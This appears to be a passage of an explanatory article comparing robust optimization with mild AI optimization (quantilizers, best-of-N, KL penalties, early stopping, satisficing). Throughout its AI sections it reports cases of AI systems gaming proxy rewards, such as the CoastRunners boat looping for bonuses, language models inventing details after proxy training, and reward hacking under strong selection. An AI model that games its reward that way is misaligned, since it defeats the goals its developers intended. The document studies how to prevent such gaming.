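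Past forecast errors also give a minimum profit for each plan. If 90% of forecasts were within $2, the farm's profit is at least the target minus 2k about 90% of the time. That minimum is $475 − $155 = $320 for the 5% plan and $300 for the nominal plan.

### What the online-grocery case tested

Zhao and colleagues' reported percentage gains come from their set-based plans, not from satisficing. The table compares the best of their conformal plans with each baseline. The ranges cover reliability levels from 60% to 95%, and the grocery figures are for 90%.

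| Baseline | Knapsack: higher value | Grocery: lower cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robust plan based on the most similar past cases | 23.2–30.7% | 20.4% |
| Robust plan based on clusters of past cases | 42.7–97.7% | – |
| Robust plan with an ellipsoid that ignores the forecast | baseline packed nothing | 27.0% |
| Forecast alone, without protection | slightly lower value (0.03–0.14%) | 7.7% |

The 97.7% gain comes from a comparison in which the baseline gave a usable plan in only 4.8% of cases. The last row is the most informative, since a company that already has a good forecast would otherwise use that forecast. The grocery figure in that row depends on the test's altered demand, which favored extra stock.

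Zhao and colleagues tested satisficing separately on 500 of the grocer's product histories, each covering a week in one store. The planner sets a target for the whole week's cost, and the solver divides it among the seven days and minimizes the sum of the daily fragilities. The researchers compared this method with a version of Long, Sim and Zhou's distributional model that uses past demand as its reference. With each of three forecasting models, satisficing around the forecast met the conditions for a plan more often than the distributional model at every target. It also had a lower average cost on the products for which all the methods found a plan.

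A poor reference can make a target unreachable. If past prices averaged $6, the farm could expect to earn at most $180 at those prices. A model that uses them as its reference would then find no plan that meets a target of $495, even when today's forecast is $10.

The grocery test gives little evidence on whether satisficing is worth its cost. Zhao and colleagues set each target 5–40% above the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge of that week's demand, which a grocer doesn't have when ordering. They also didn't compare satisficing with planning from the forecast alone or with their own set-based plans.

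### Choosing the percentage

A manager usually knows how much money is available for protection. Choosing an uncertainty set requires judging hundreds of possible errors, and the manager sees its cost only after solving the problem. Ales and Elloumi make a similar argument about a rival method that limits the number of changes per scenario. They think a decision maker can choose an acceptable percentage loss more easily than that limit.

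A modeler who fixes the acceptable loss must still describe the uncertainty. Light robustness requires an uncertainty set, and robust satisficing requires a distance measure and sometimes a limit on what is possible. In the grocery problem, if demand could rise without limit, every plan that met the target would have the same minimum fragility, because each extra unit of demand eventually adds the full shortage cost. Zhao and colleagues therefore capped each product's daily demand at its highest value in the previous 90 days, or at the forecast if that was higher.

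The target may be arbitrary, because nothing in these methods makes 2% a better choice than 5%. The result also depends on what the percentage refers to. In the drug factory, a cap of 1% of profit would exclude the robust plan, while a cap of 1% of revenue would allow it.

A cap on the loss can also be too low for the problem. A designer who let the antenna's sidelobe level worsen by only 5% would have excluded both robust designs, even though the nominal one was useless when built. If failure is unacceptable, as it is for a building, the designer has to set the required protection before the acceptable loss.

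When some failures are tolerable, the planner can solve the problem for several permitted losses before choosing one. On the railway, raising the permitted loss from 2% to 5% costs about 2,450 more and avoids another 34 frequency changes over the ten scenarios, which works out to about 72 per change avoided. The operator can compare that figure with what a change costs in staff time and missed trains.

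## Calculating what a deliberately weakened AI optimizer gives up

A railway that caps the cost of its timetable still assumes that it measures cost correctly, but an AI system's objective is often only a proxy for the intended goal, and hard optimization can damage whatever the objective omits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, mentions a system trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It drove in a small circle to collect the same bonus repeatedly and never finished the race. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, and such a system would have no reason to avoid causing a crash.

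Let U(a) be the utility that the AI system estimates for action a, and let c(a) be the harm that this estimate leaves out. The true value of the action is then U(a) − c(a).

### Choosing at random among the best actions

Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, such as how likely a person is to take each possible action. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by U and keeps the best ones, up to a total base probability of q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities, so each action kept in full becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability.

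Suppose human traders make an ordinary trade 90% of the time, a good one 9% of the time and an exceptional one 1% of the time. The expected profits are $5,000, $8,000 and $10,000, but the exceptional trade also does $20,000 of damage that the profit figure leaves out. A 10% quantilizer makes the good trade with probability 90% and the exceptional one with probability 10%.

| Policy | Expected profit | Expected hidden damage | True value |
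|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the traders | $5,320 | $200 | $5,120 |
| 10% quantilizer | $8,200 | $2,000 | $6,200 |
| Maximize profit | $10,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |

The quantilizer earns 18% less profit than the maximizer, but its true value is $16,200 higher.

Its hidden damage is ten times that of the traders, which is the most it can be. If P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then P(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. For any hidden cost that is zero or positive,

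sum of P(a)c(a) ≤ sum of (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × average hidden cost under γ.

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, only that actions from the base distribution do little harm on average.

### The quantilizer as a robust plan

Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same protection has a higher expected utility. The proof can be written as a robust optimization problem. The uncertainty set contains every non-negative cost function whose average under γ is at most k, and the planner chooses P to

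maximize the smallest value, over all c in the set, of the sum of P(a)(U(a) − c(a)).

1. For a given P, the worst cost function puts all the harm on the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor, P(a)/γ(a). It sets that action's cost to k/γ(a), which makes the expected cost k times the factor.
2. Call the largest factor 1/q. The guaranteed value is then the average of U minus k/q, and every action satisfies P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.
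3. For a fixed q, the planner only has to maximize the average of U under these limits. The best solution gives the highest-ranked action its full limit, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1. The chosen actions then have a total base probability of q, so this policy is the q-quantilizer.

The last step is the same as packing a knapsack with divisible items in order of value. Always choosing the best action gives a much weaker guarantee. If that action has a base probability of one in a million, its hidden cost can be a million times k, and if the base distribution never produces it, the cost has no limit.

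The robust problem also determines the best q. Suppose U has a standard normal distribution under γ. The table gives the q with the highest guaranteed value for three levels of hidden cost.

| Average hidden cost under γ | Best q | Average estimated utility | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 3.02 | 2.72 |

A 1% quantilizer would be a poor choice if the average hidden cost were 0.1, because its hidden cost could be as high as 10 while its gain in estimated utility would be 2.67.

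### The loss depends on how rare the best actions are

If estimated utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2. A 1% quantilizer therefore averages 0.995 and gives up 0.5% of the maximum.

If utility is normally distributed, the average of the top fraction q, in standard deviations above the mean, is the standard normal density at the cut-off divided by q. This is the same calculation as for the van's heaviest loads under CVaR. For q = 1%, the cut-off is 2.33 and the average is 0.0267/0.01, or 2.67. A normal distribution has no maximum, so the comparison is with the best of a million draws, which averages about 4.9.

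| q | Limit on hidden cost, relative to γ | Uniform: average utility | Uniform: share of the possible gain over γ | Normal: standard deviations above the mean | Normal: share of the gain from a million draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 0.75 | 50% | 0.80 | 16% |
| 10% | 10 times | 0.95 | 90% | 1.75 | 36% |
| 1% | 100 times | 0.995 | 99% | 2.67 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 0.9995 | 99.9% | 3.37 | 69% |

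If utility is normally distributed, the loss also depends on how many draws the maximizer takes. The average best of n draws grows roughly like √(2 ln n), a result used in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The best of a trillion draws would average about 7 standard deviations above the mean, so the 1% quantilizer would achieve less than 40% of the maximizer's gain.

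The loss can also be almost total. Suppose one in a million plans from the base distribution would cure a disease and the rest would do nothing. A 1% quantilizer picks the cure with probability 0.01%. To pick it every time, q would have to fall from 1% to one in a million, and the hidden harm could then be a million times that of the base distribution. *Mild optimization* raises a similar objection, that a quantilizer would probably fall short whenever good long-run outcomes are very unlikely under the status quo.

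### Limits of the bound

The bound requires hidden effects to be harmful or neutral. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions have hidden benefits of 1,000 and the other half have hidden harms of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, but a 50% quantilizer could choose only harmful actions. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but their harm is limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximization.

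Repeated decisions also weaken the protection. A 50% quantilizer that makes 20 separate decisions can make a particular sequence of actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the base distribution. This matters if the harm comes from the combination, as it might when many small trades together move a market. Applying the quantilizer once to whole sequences brings the limit back to a factor of two. But the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, and SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximizing AI designs, points out that searching a large share of them soon becomes impractical.

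### Early experiments with quantilizers

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a proxy that differed from the true goal. In Mountain Car, the goal was to reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, while the true goal was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

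The quantilizers learned to copy the human demonstrations with the best proxy scores. Carey compared them with a system that copied all the demonstrations and with one trained to maximize the proxy. In all three games, the maximizer had a high proxy score but poor true performance, and the quantilizers beat it. Only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper was substantially better than the system that copied all the demonstrations, and in the other two games the quantilizers were somewhat worse than that system.

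One possible reason is a lack of data. Hopper had 3,835 demonstrations, so the top 1% contained 38. Video Pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied, had 380, so its top 1% contained about four. The results support optimizing a bad proxy with some restraint rather than maximizing it fully, but they don't establish that a quantilizer is worth using when the demonstrations are already good.

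### Limited selection in current systems

More recent experiments mostly test other restraints. A common one is best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N candidates and a proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-N makes no action more than N times as likely as it is under the model alone, so the average harm that the proxy misses is at most N times as high. The best of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than the 2.67 averaged by a 1% quantilizer, which has the same bound. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-N can return only what the base model would produce, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability under the base model and the number of draws.

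For any such restraint,

loss on the true goal = loss on the proxy − hidden cost avoided.

The amount a weakened optimizer gives up can be positive or negative. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), as selection becomes stronger, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues measured both sides of this equation on simulated robot tasks in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026). At each step, a program predicted the results of up to 75 candidate movements and scored each movement for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to these predictions, then rescored the chosen movements without the errors.

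In a task that involved placing a frying pan, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the proxy score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Limiting the search to five candidates would therefore have reduced the proxy score by 39% without reducing the accurate score. However, this was one of the worst cases. Over all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% despite the proxy's errors, so allowing only one candidate would have lowered the rate by 3.2 percentage points.

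A milder option is soft selection, which usually picks a high-scoring candidate but not always the highest. The table shows the settings the researchers highlight for each type of error. Each cell gives the safe completion rate, followed by the share of attempts with a safety violation.

| Error in the predictions | No selection | Soft selection from 75 | Best of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 43.8%, 10.3% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 48.7%, 7.8% |
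| Arm responds too strongly | 43.8%, 10.3% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 47.8%, 9.5% |
| Noisy object positions | 43.8%, 10.3% | 45.8%, 8.2% | 44.5%, 9.8% |

Soft selection had a negative price of robustness in these tests, meaning that it improved results on the true goal. A much softer setting lost most of the gain over no selection. With 600 attempts per setting, chance could explain a difference of four points, and the researchers had tried several settings on the same tasks. With two of the flawed predictors, soft selection also did better than choosing the best of 75 with perfect predictions, which scored 49.8%. Besides chance, a likely reason is that the predictions covered only five control steps, so even an error-free score was a proxy for finishing the task.

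Results for language models are similar. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that soft selection reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that, for most numbers of candidates, combining the proxy's score with a penalty for unfamiliar responses worked better than using either alone.

### Penalties for departing from a base policy

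Developers who train a language model on a proxy often penalize its KL divergence from the original model. This divergence is the average of ln(P(a)/γ(a)) over the trained model's outputs. A 1% quantilizer has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6. Aouad and colleagues prove that a divergence of K raises normally distributed true reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 3.03 for this quantilizer.

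That is more than the quantilizer's 2.67, but a KL limit doesn't bound hidden cost in the same way. With a divergence of 4.6, a policy could take one action 20% of the time even if that action's base probability were about one in 120 billion. The quantilizer would take it with at most 100 times its base probability.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the amount of data behind the proxy limits the gain. With M comparisons between responses, true reward can rise by at most

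σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%. Departing further from the base model than the data support can raise the proxy score but not this limit, so a developer gives up little of the true goal by stopping there.

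In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained small language models against a proxy with a KL penalty and used two larger reward models as stand-ins for true quality. At the end of training, 41–66% of the gain on the proxy had no matching gain in quality. In one run, quality peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, so stopping there would have lowered the proxy score without measurably lowering quality.

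With a very weak penalty, quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak. With penalties ten and fifty times as strong, it fell by at most 0.007. These figures don't show which penalty gave the best model, because a strong penalty can also keep quality from rising.

An average can also hide serious failures. After training against one proxy, the models left 67% and 98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. After training against the other, they invented details about nonexistent things in 97–100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%.

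### Stopping training early

Early stopping limits optimization without changing the objective, but the developer has to choose when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) compared rules for ending training runs. Rules that stopped every run at a fixed point ended 64.5% of the healthy runs, which were still improving normally. *EvalStop* instead used separate evaluations of quality and wrongly stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss plateaued worked poorly because the loss plateaued at similar points in good and bad runs. That rule missed more than 60% of the bad runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones.

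*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting models won more often than models trained with a KL penalty. One explanation is that the penalty restrains the model throughout training, even while the proxy reward is still a good guide.

### Satisficing and aspirations

A satisficing AI system accepts any policy whose expected utility, as measured by a proxy, reaches a threshold. On this proxy, it gives up at most the difference between the maximum and the threshold, but the rule doesn't limit harm that the proxy fails to measure. Unlike robust satisficing, the rule doesn't specify which acceptable policy the system chooses. *Mild optimization* warns that building or becoming a maximizer can be an acceptable policy. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely to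 do this if policies that hand decisions to a maximizer are rare under its base distribution.

The threshold also has to be attainable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learner that rates actions by how far their results are above or below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the learner keeps exploring and never settles on an action.

SatisfIA's aspiration-based agents aim for an expected result that equals a target rather than one that meets or exceeds it. In one of the project's examples, an agent can buy either three or six apples. If the target is five, it can buy three with probability 1/3 and six with probability 2/3. The designer chooses the loss in advance, here one apple out of a possible six. The project proves that an agent can meet its target exactly if the target lies between the lowest and highest expected results and the agent's model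 of the world is correct.

Meeting a target on average can still be disastrous. In an example from the SatisfIA project, an agent that must restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could do so on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's algorithm therefore mixes less extreme actions and applies separate safety criteria, such as limits on how much the agent changes its surroundings. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the method to ranges of acceptable results and to several goals at once.

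Many policies can meet a target, so the agent can choose a safe one, but the choice is only as good as the safety criteria. Unlike a quantilizer, a target alone doesn't bound hidden harm. The basic algorithm must also calculate the best and worst achievable results before it acts, so the agent still has to solve the maximization problem, even though it doesn't carry out the solution.

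## Testing whether robustness prices predict the cost of weakened AI optimization

A 1% quantilizer may lose 0.5% of the maximum utility or nearly half of the possible gain, depending on how utility varies across its base distribution. Measured prices of robustness would predict this loss more reliably, if they carry over to AI systems. They correspond to the loss on the proxy, because the default price of robustness also counts only value as measured by the model's objective.

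### Reasons to expect similar losses

A robust planner and the designer of a mild optimizer both accept a lower modelled score because the model may be wrong. In many planning problems the sacrifice is small. Protecting against 1% errors in the coefficients had a median price of 0.3% in the NETLIB problems, and the railway avoided 38% of its frequency changes by paying 1% more. Such problems have plans that score almost as well as the optimum and are much more robust. If AI tasks also have such plans, a system could stop short of the maximum and lose little of its modelled score.

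The two approaches also share some mathematics. A quantilizer solves one kind of robust problem, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found a similar link for another mild method. They assume that the designer has a reference policy, and that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy in the situations this policy reaches. The uncertainty set contains every reward function with that correlation. In standard deviations of reward under the reference policy, a new policy's worst-case gain over the reference policy is

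rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²),

where G is its gain on the proxy and D is its chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far it departs from the reference policy. The formula has a short explanation:

1. Every reward in the set equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy.
2. The worst remainder is lowest in the situations that the new policy reaches more often than the reference policy does.
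3. D measures the whole shift between the policies, and G² is the part that the proxy accounts for. The remainder can exploit only the rest, so it costs at most √(D − G²).

A robust planner with this set therefore maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), an existing mild method, maximizes G minus a multiple of √D, which is nearly the same objective. The formula also shows how much restraint a given error requires. For a normally distributed proxy and r = 0.9, a 20% quantilizer gains at least 0.64, but a 1% quantilizer could lose 1.78.

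None of this shows that the losses are similar in size. No study discussed here has measured whether they are, so the direction of each bias below is inferred from theory and worked examples.

### A full search among safer plans

A robust planner excludes unprotected plans and then optimizes as hard as before over the rest, whereas a mild optimizer chooses less selectively. In the diet problem, suppose a quantilizer treats all diets that meet the nominal requirement as equally likely and keeps those that cost no more than the robust diet, which costs 7.20.

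| Diet | Average cost | Average shortfall if apples hold 8 mg | Servings of apples | Glasses of juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 6.00 | 12 mg | 6 | 0 |
| Robust | 7.20 | 0 mg | 0 | 3 |
| Mild | 6.80 | 4.8 mg | 4.4 | 1 |

The mild diet costs 13% more than the nominal one and still supplies too little vitamin C when apples are low in it. Light robustness, which minimizes the shortfall, would reduce it to 4.0 mg for the same money. Prices from robust planning therefore understate what a mild optimizer must give up for the same protection against a known error, though only slightly in a problem with two foods.

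The last two columns matter if one of the foods does harm that the objective leaves out. The mild diet is never the most harmful of the three. If the juice is harmful, the robust diet does three times as much harm as the average mild diet, and if the apples are harmful, the nominal diet does the most harm.

One defense of robust planning is that the planner chose the wrong uncertainty set. Liu and colleagues' formula supports this, because full optimization over a set of possible objectives produces restraint. But most of the prices measured in logistics, radiotherapy and structural design come from optimizing over sets of possible data, so they don't include the cost of that restraint.

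### Errors that nobody has listed

Fully optimizing an objective does little damage if its errors are known to be small. If the proxy is within ε of the true utility for every action, the action with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best action, because its score can be ε too high and the best action's score ε too low. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends this to endless sequences of decisions, where the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the utility of each step is at most 1, the total utility is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most a fraction 2ε of that maximum. With errors of 1%, weaker optimization could therefore improve the true result by at most 2 percentage points.

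Mild optimization is meant for objectives without such a limit. *Mild optimization* recommends it even when a system's other safety measures seem sound, since weaker optimization is less likely to break a measure with a hidden flaw. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how an apparently good proxy can fail. A generator produces each of two ordinary outputs 49% of the time and a third output 2% of the time. The proxy is positively correlated with acceptability. However, the third output scores highest, mainly because of a spurious component, so a maximizer would always choose it.

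Gancarova and Todd (2018), in *A Robust Robust Optimization Result*, show that a 5.7° error in the direction of a linear objective causes little loss on average, but in an unlucky case can cause a loss of up to 39% of the range between the best and worst plans. This can happen if the feasible region fits inside a ball of radius 1 and is only known to contain a ball of radius 0.2 with the same center. With an error of 60°, even the average loss is 25% of the average range.

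Published prices of robustness mostly concern data errors of a few percent, so when the objective is badly wrong, they probably understate both how much a mild optimizer gives up on the proxy and how much it can gain on the true goal.

Results from Liu and colleagues show that a robust method's performance can depend heavily on listing the right errors. They tested a second robust method, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features. In a traffic task, its worst-case result was 0.20 above the reference policy for rewards made from those features, but 0.12 below when the rewards could also depend on commuting time, which the proxy leaves out. Their general method, which doesn't make this assumption, was 0.06 below in both tests. In a pandemic task, the second method fell from 0.65 above to 0.17 below, but the general method did worse in both tests, at 1.11 below.

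Engineers have some experience protecting against unlisted errors with fixed safety factors, which can cover design mistakes that the calculations omit. In the structural example, adding 16% more strength cut the probability of failure after such a mistake by a factor of eleven. Mild optimization also requires some knowledge of the error, because a quantilizer's limit on harm doubles if the average hidden harm under its base distribution is twice the designer's estimate.

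### Good plans that the base distribution rarely produces

An uncertainty set describes possible data, whereas a quantilizer's loss depends on how often its base distribution over actions produces good ones.

Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent choices, each worth between 0 and 1, and the base distribution makes every value equally likely. The best plan is worth 100, but a 1% quantilizer averages only 57.7, because high and low values mostly cancel, so the total is rarely far from 50. Only about one random plan in 10¹⁵⁸ is worth at least 99. The solver in a robust planning problem can find such plans however rare they are. A low price of robustness therefore shows that good protected plans exist, but a mild optimizer may almost never choose one.

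A better base distribution reduces the loss. If a novice's plans average 50 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the scores are roughly normally distributed, a 1% quantilizer averages 77 and gives up 23% of the maximum. If an expert's plans average 80 with a standard deviation of 5, a quantilizer with the same q averages 93 and gives up 7%. Robustness prices could overestimate or underestimate this loss, but they are likely to be far too low for an unskilled base distribution.

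The designer also has to find a safe distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing with taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from. How selective the system should be is also an open question. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold as given and asks whether an agent could adjust it while learning. Liu and colleagues' method needs a value for r, and they report that there is not yet a principled way to choose the best one.

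Some uncertainty sets in robust planning also depend on a distribution, so the contrast with robust planning is not complete. Conformal sets are built from past forecast errors, and Liu and colleagues build their set from the reference policy. Language models may also be closer to the expert than to the random planner, because they often produce competent answers before any selection. If so, losses of a few percent are plausible on tasks where ordinary answers are already close to the best.

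### Long sequences and competitors

The price of robustness is usually measured over a whole plan, but a mild AI system may lose some value at every step. Suppose it loses 1% at each of 100 steps, and each step multiplies the result of the previous one, as with reinvested profits. The system then keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the full value, so 1% would greatly underestimate the total loss.

If the results of the steps add up instead, losing 1% at each step reduces the total by 1%. Failures can also compound. If an unrestrained system has a 2% chance of losing everything at each step, its expected result after 100 steps is 13% of the full value, compared with 37% for a mild system that loses 1% at each step but never fails. The mild system does better on average as long as its loss per step is smaller than the unrestrained system's chance of failure per step, however many steps there are.

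A strong guarantee also sacrifices more performance when the sequence of choices is long. Picking from the top 1% at each of the 100 choices separately would raise the quantilizer's average from 57.7 to 99.5, but it would no longer protect against harmful combinations of choices. That protection requires selecting among whole sequences and accepting the much lower average.

Competition can also magnify a small loss. Suppose each customer compares one product from each of two developers and buys the better one, and the mild developer's products are on average 1% worse. If the quality of each developer's products has a standard deviation of 10%, the mild developer still wins 47% of the sales. If the standard deviation is 1%, it wins 24%, and at 0.25% it wins almost none. The robust planning studies leave this effect out because they don't model competitors.

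An unrestrained competitor also suffers from its own failures, and this may offset its lead. This applies only if the harm falls on the competitor or on customers who can recognize its cause. If the harm falls on other people, as in a market crash, restraint remains a disadvantage unless a rule binds everyone.

### A benefit that depends on unknown harm

Planners who have listed the possible errors can simulate what protection would achieve. The typhoon tutorial, *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, first places supplies for the most likely storm track. It then keeps those stocks fixed and replans deliveries for five possible landfalls, treating any stock in the storm's path as lost. Finally, it weights the results by each landfall's probability to get an expected delivery time and an expected shortage.

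The designer of a mild optimizer has no such list of hidden harms, and past failures may be a poor guide. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that known examples of agents exploiting flawed rewards are typically unintended but benign. An estimate based on them would make restraint look hardly worthwhile, and would be badly wrong if more capable systems can do more damage. The average gains of robust plans, such as 5.6% in the drug factory, can't be used instead, because they come from errors the planners had listed.

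The designer can still calculate how much harm restraint must prevent to justify the loss in proxy score. If restraint lowers the score from 100 to 95, it is worthwhile when it prevents more than 5 units of hidden harm on average. For a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, restraint has to lower the probability by more than half a percentage point. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that restraint lowers it by more than that.

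### A direct test

A fair test would solve the same problems with nominal, robust and mild optimization. Existing studies cover parts of this test. Carey scored maximizers, quantilizers and imitators on the proxy, true performance and hidden loss, but did not test a robust method. Liu and colleagues compared ORPO with their general robust method on five simulated tasks, but their main results include no policy that maximizes the proxy without restraint.

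The results are relative to the reference policy. Like the robust method, the second version of ORPO trains for longer on estimating how far it has departed from that policy.

| Task | True reward: ORPO | True reward: ORPO, better estimates | True reward: robust | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 10.3 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
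| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model training | 8.3 | – | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The robust method earned 25–35% less true reward than the original ORPO in three tasks and more in the other two. It did at least as well as the version of ORPO with better estimates in all four tasks that had a result. In the traffic task, better estimates alone reduced ORPO's true reward by 39%, so implementation details can matter more than the choice between a mild and a robust method.

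The robust method's better worst cases are less surprising, since it optimizes for them. These worst cases also leave out situations that the reference policy never reaches, where nothing limits the harm. The tuning may have favored ORPO on true reward, because Liu and colleagues point out that ORPO's usual procedure chooses its strength using the true reward, which a developer could not do in practice.

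The following procedure would fill the gaps. It is a proposal, and none of these studies carried it out in full.

1. Collect problems with a known objective, such as inventory, routing and simulated robot tasks. Remove part of each objective to create a proxy, and add data errors of a stated size.
2. Solve each problem nominally, robustly against the stated data errors, and mildly, with the same model and computing time. Add an imitator of the base distribution and a quantilizer that chooses only among robust plans.
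3. Set the strength of each method without using the removed part of the objective. Compare the methods at equal losses of modelled value, such as 1%, 2% and 5%.
4. Score every plan on modelled value, on realized value after any repairs, and on hidden harm.
5. Repeat the test with other removed parts and with stronger optimizers.

For hidden harm, the researchers could start from the measure in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which averages the absolute gap between proxy and true reward over the situations that a policy reaches. The test should count only the cases in which the proxy is too high, because the absolute gap also counts unexpectedly good results as failures.

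Testing stronger optimizers matters because some failures appear only under strong optimization. *Embedded Agency* argues that failures in which another agent manipulates the proxy are especially hard to observe at low levels of optimization. Rare failures also take many runs to detect. Even 3,000 runs without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of disaster per run is below about 0.1%.

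The researchers would then plot each problem's price of robustness against the loss on the proxy from a mild method of fixed strength. If problems with a low price also had a small loss, designers could use published prices as a guide to the loss from mild optimization. The example with 100 choices suggests that the relationship would be weak for an unskilled base distribution. It could be stronger for a system whose ordinary outputs are already close to the best.
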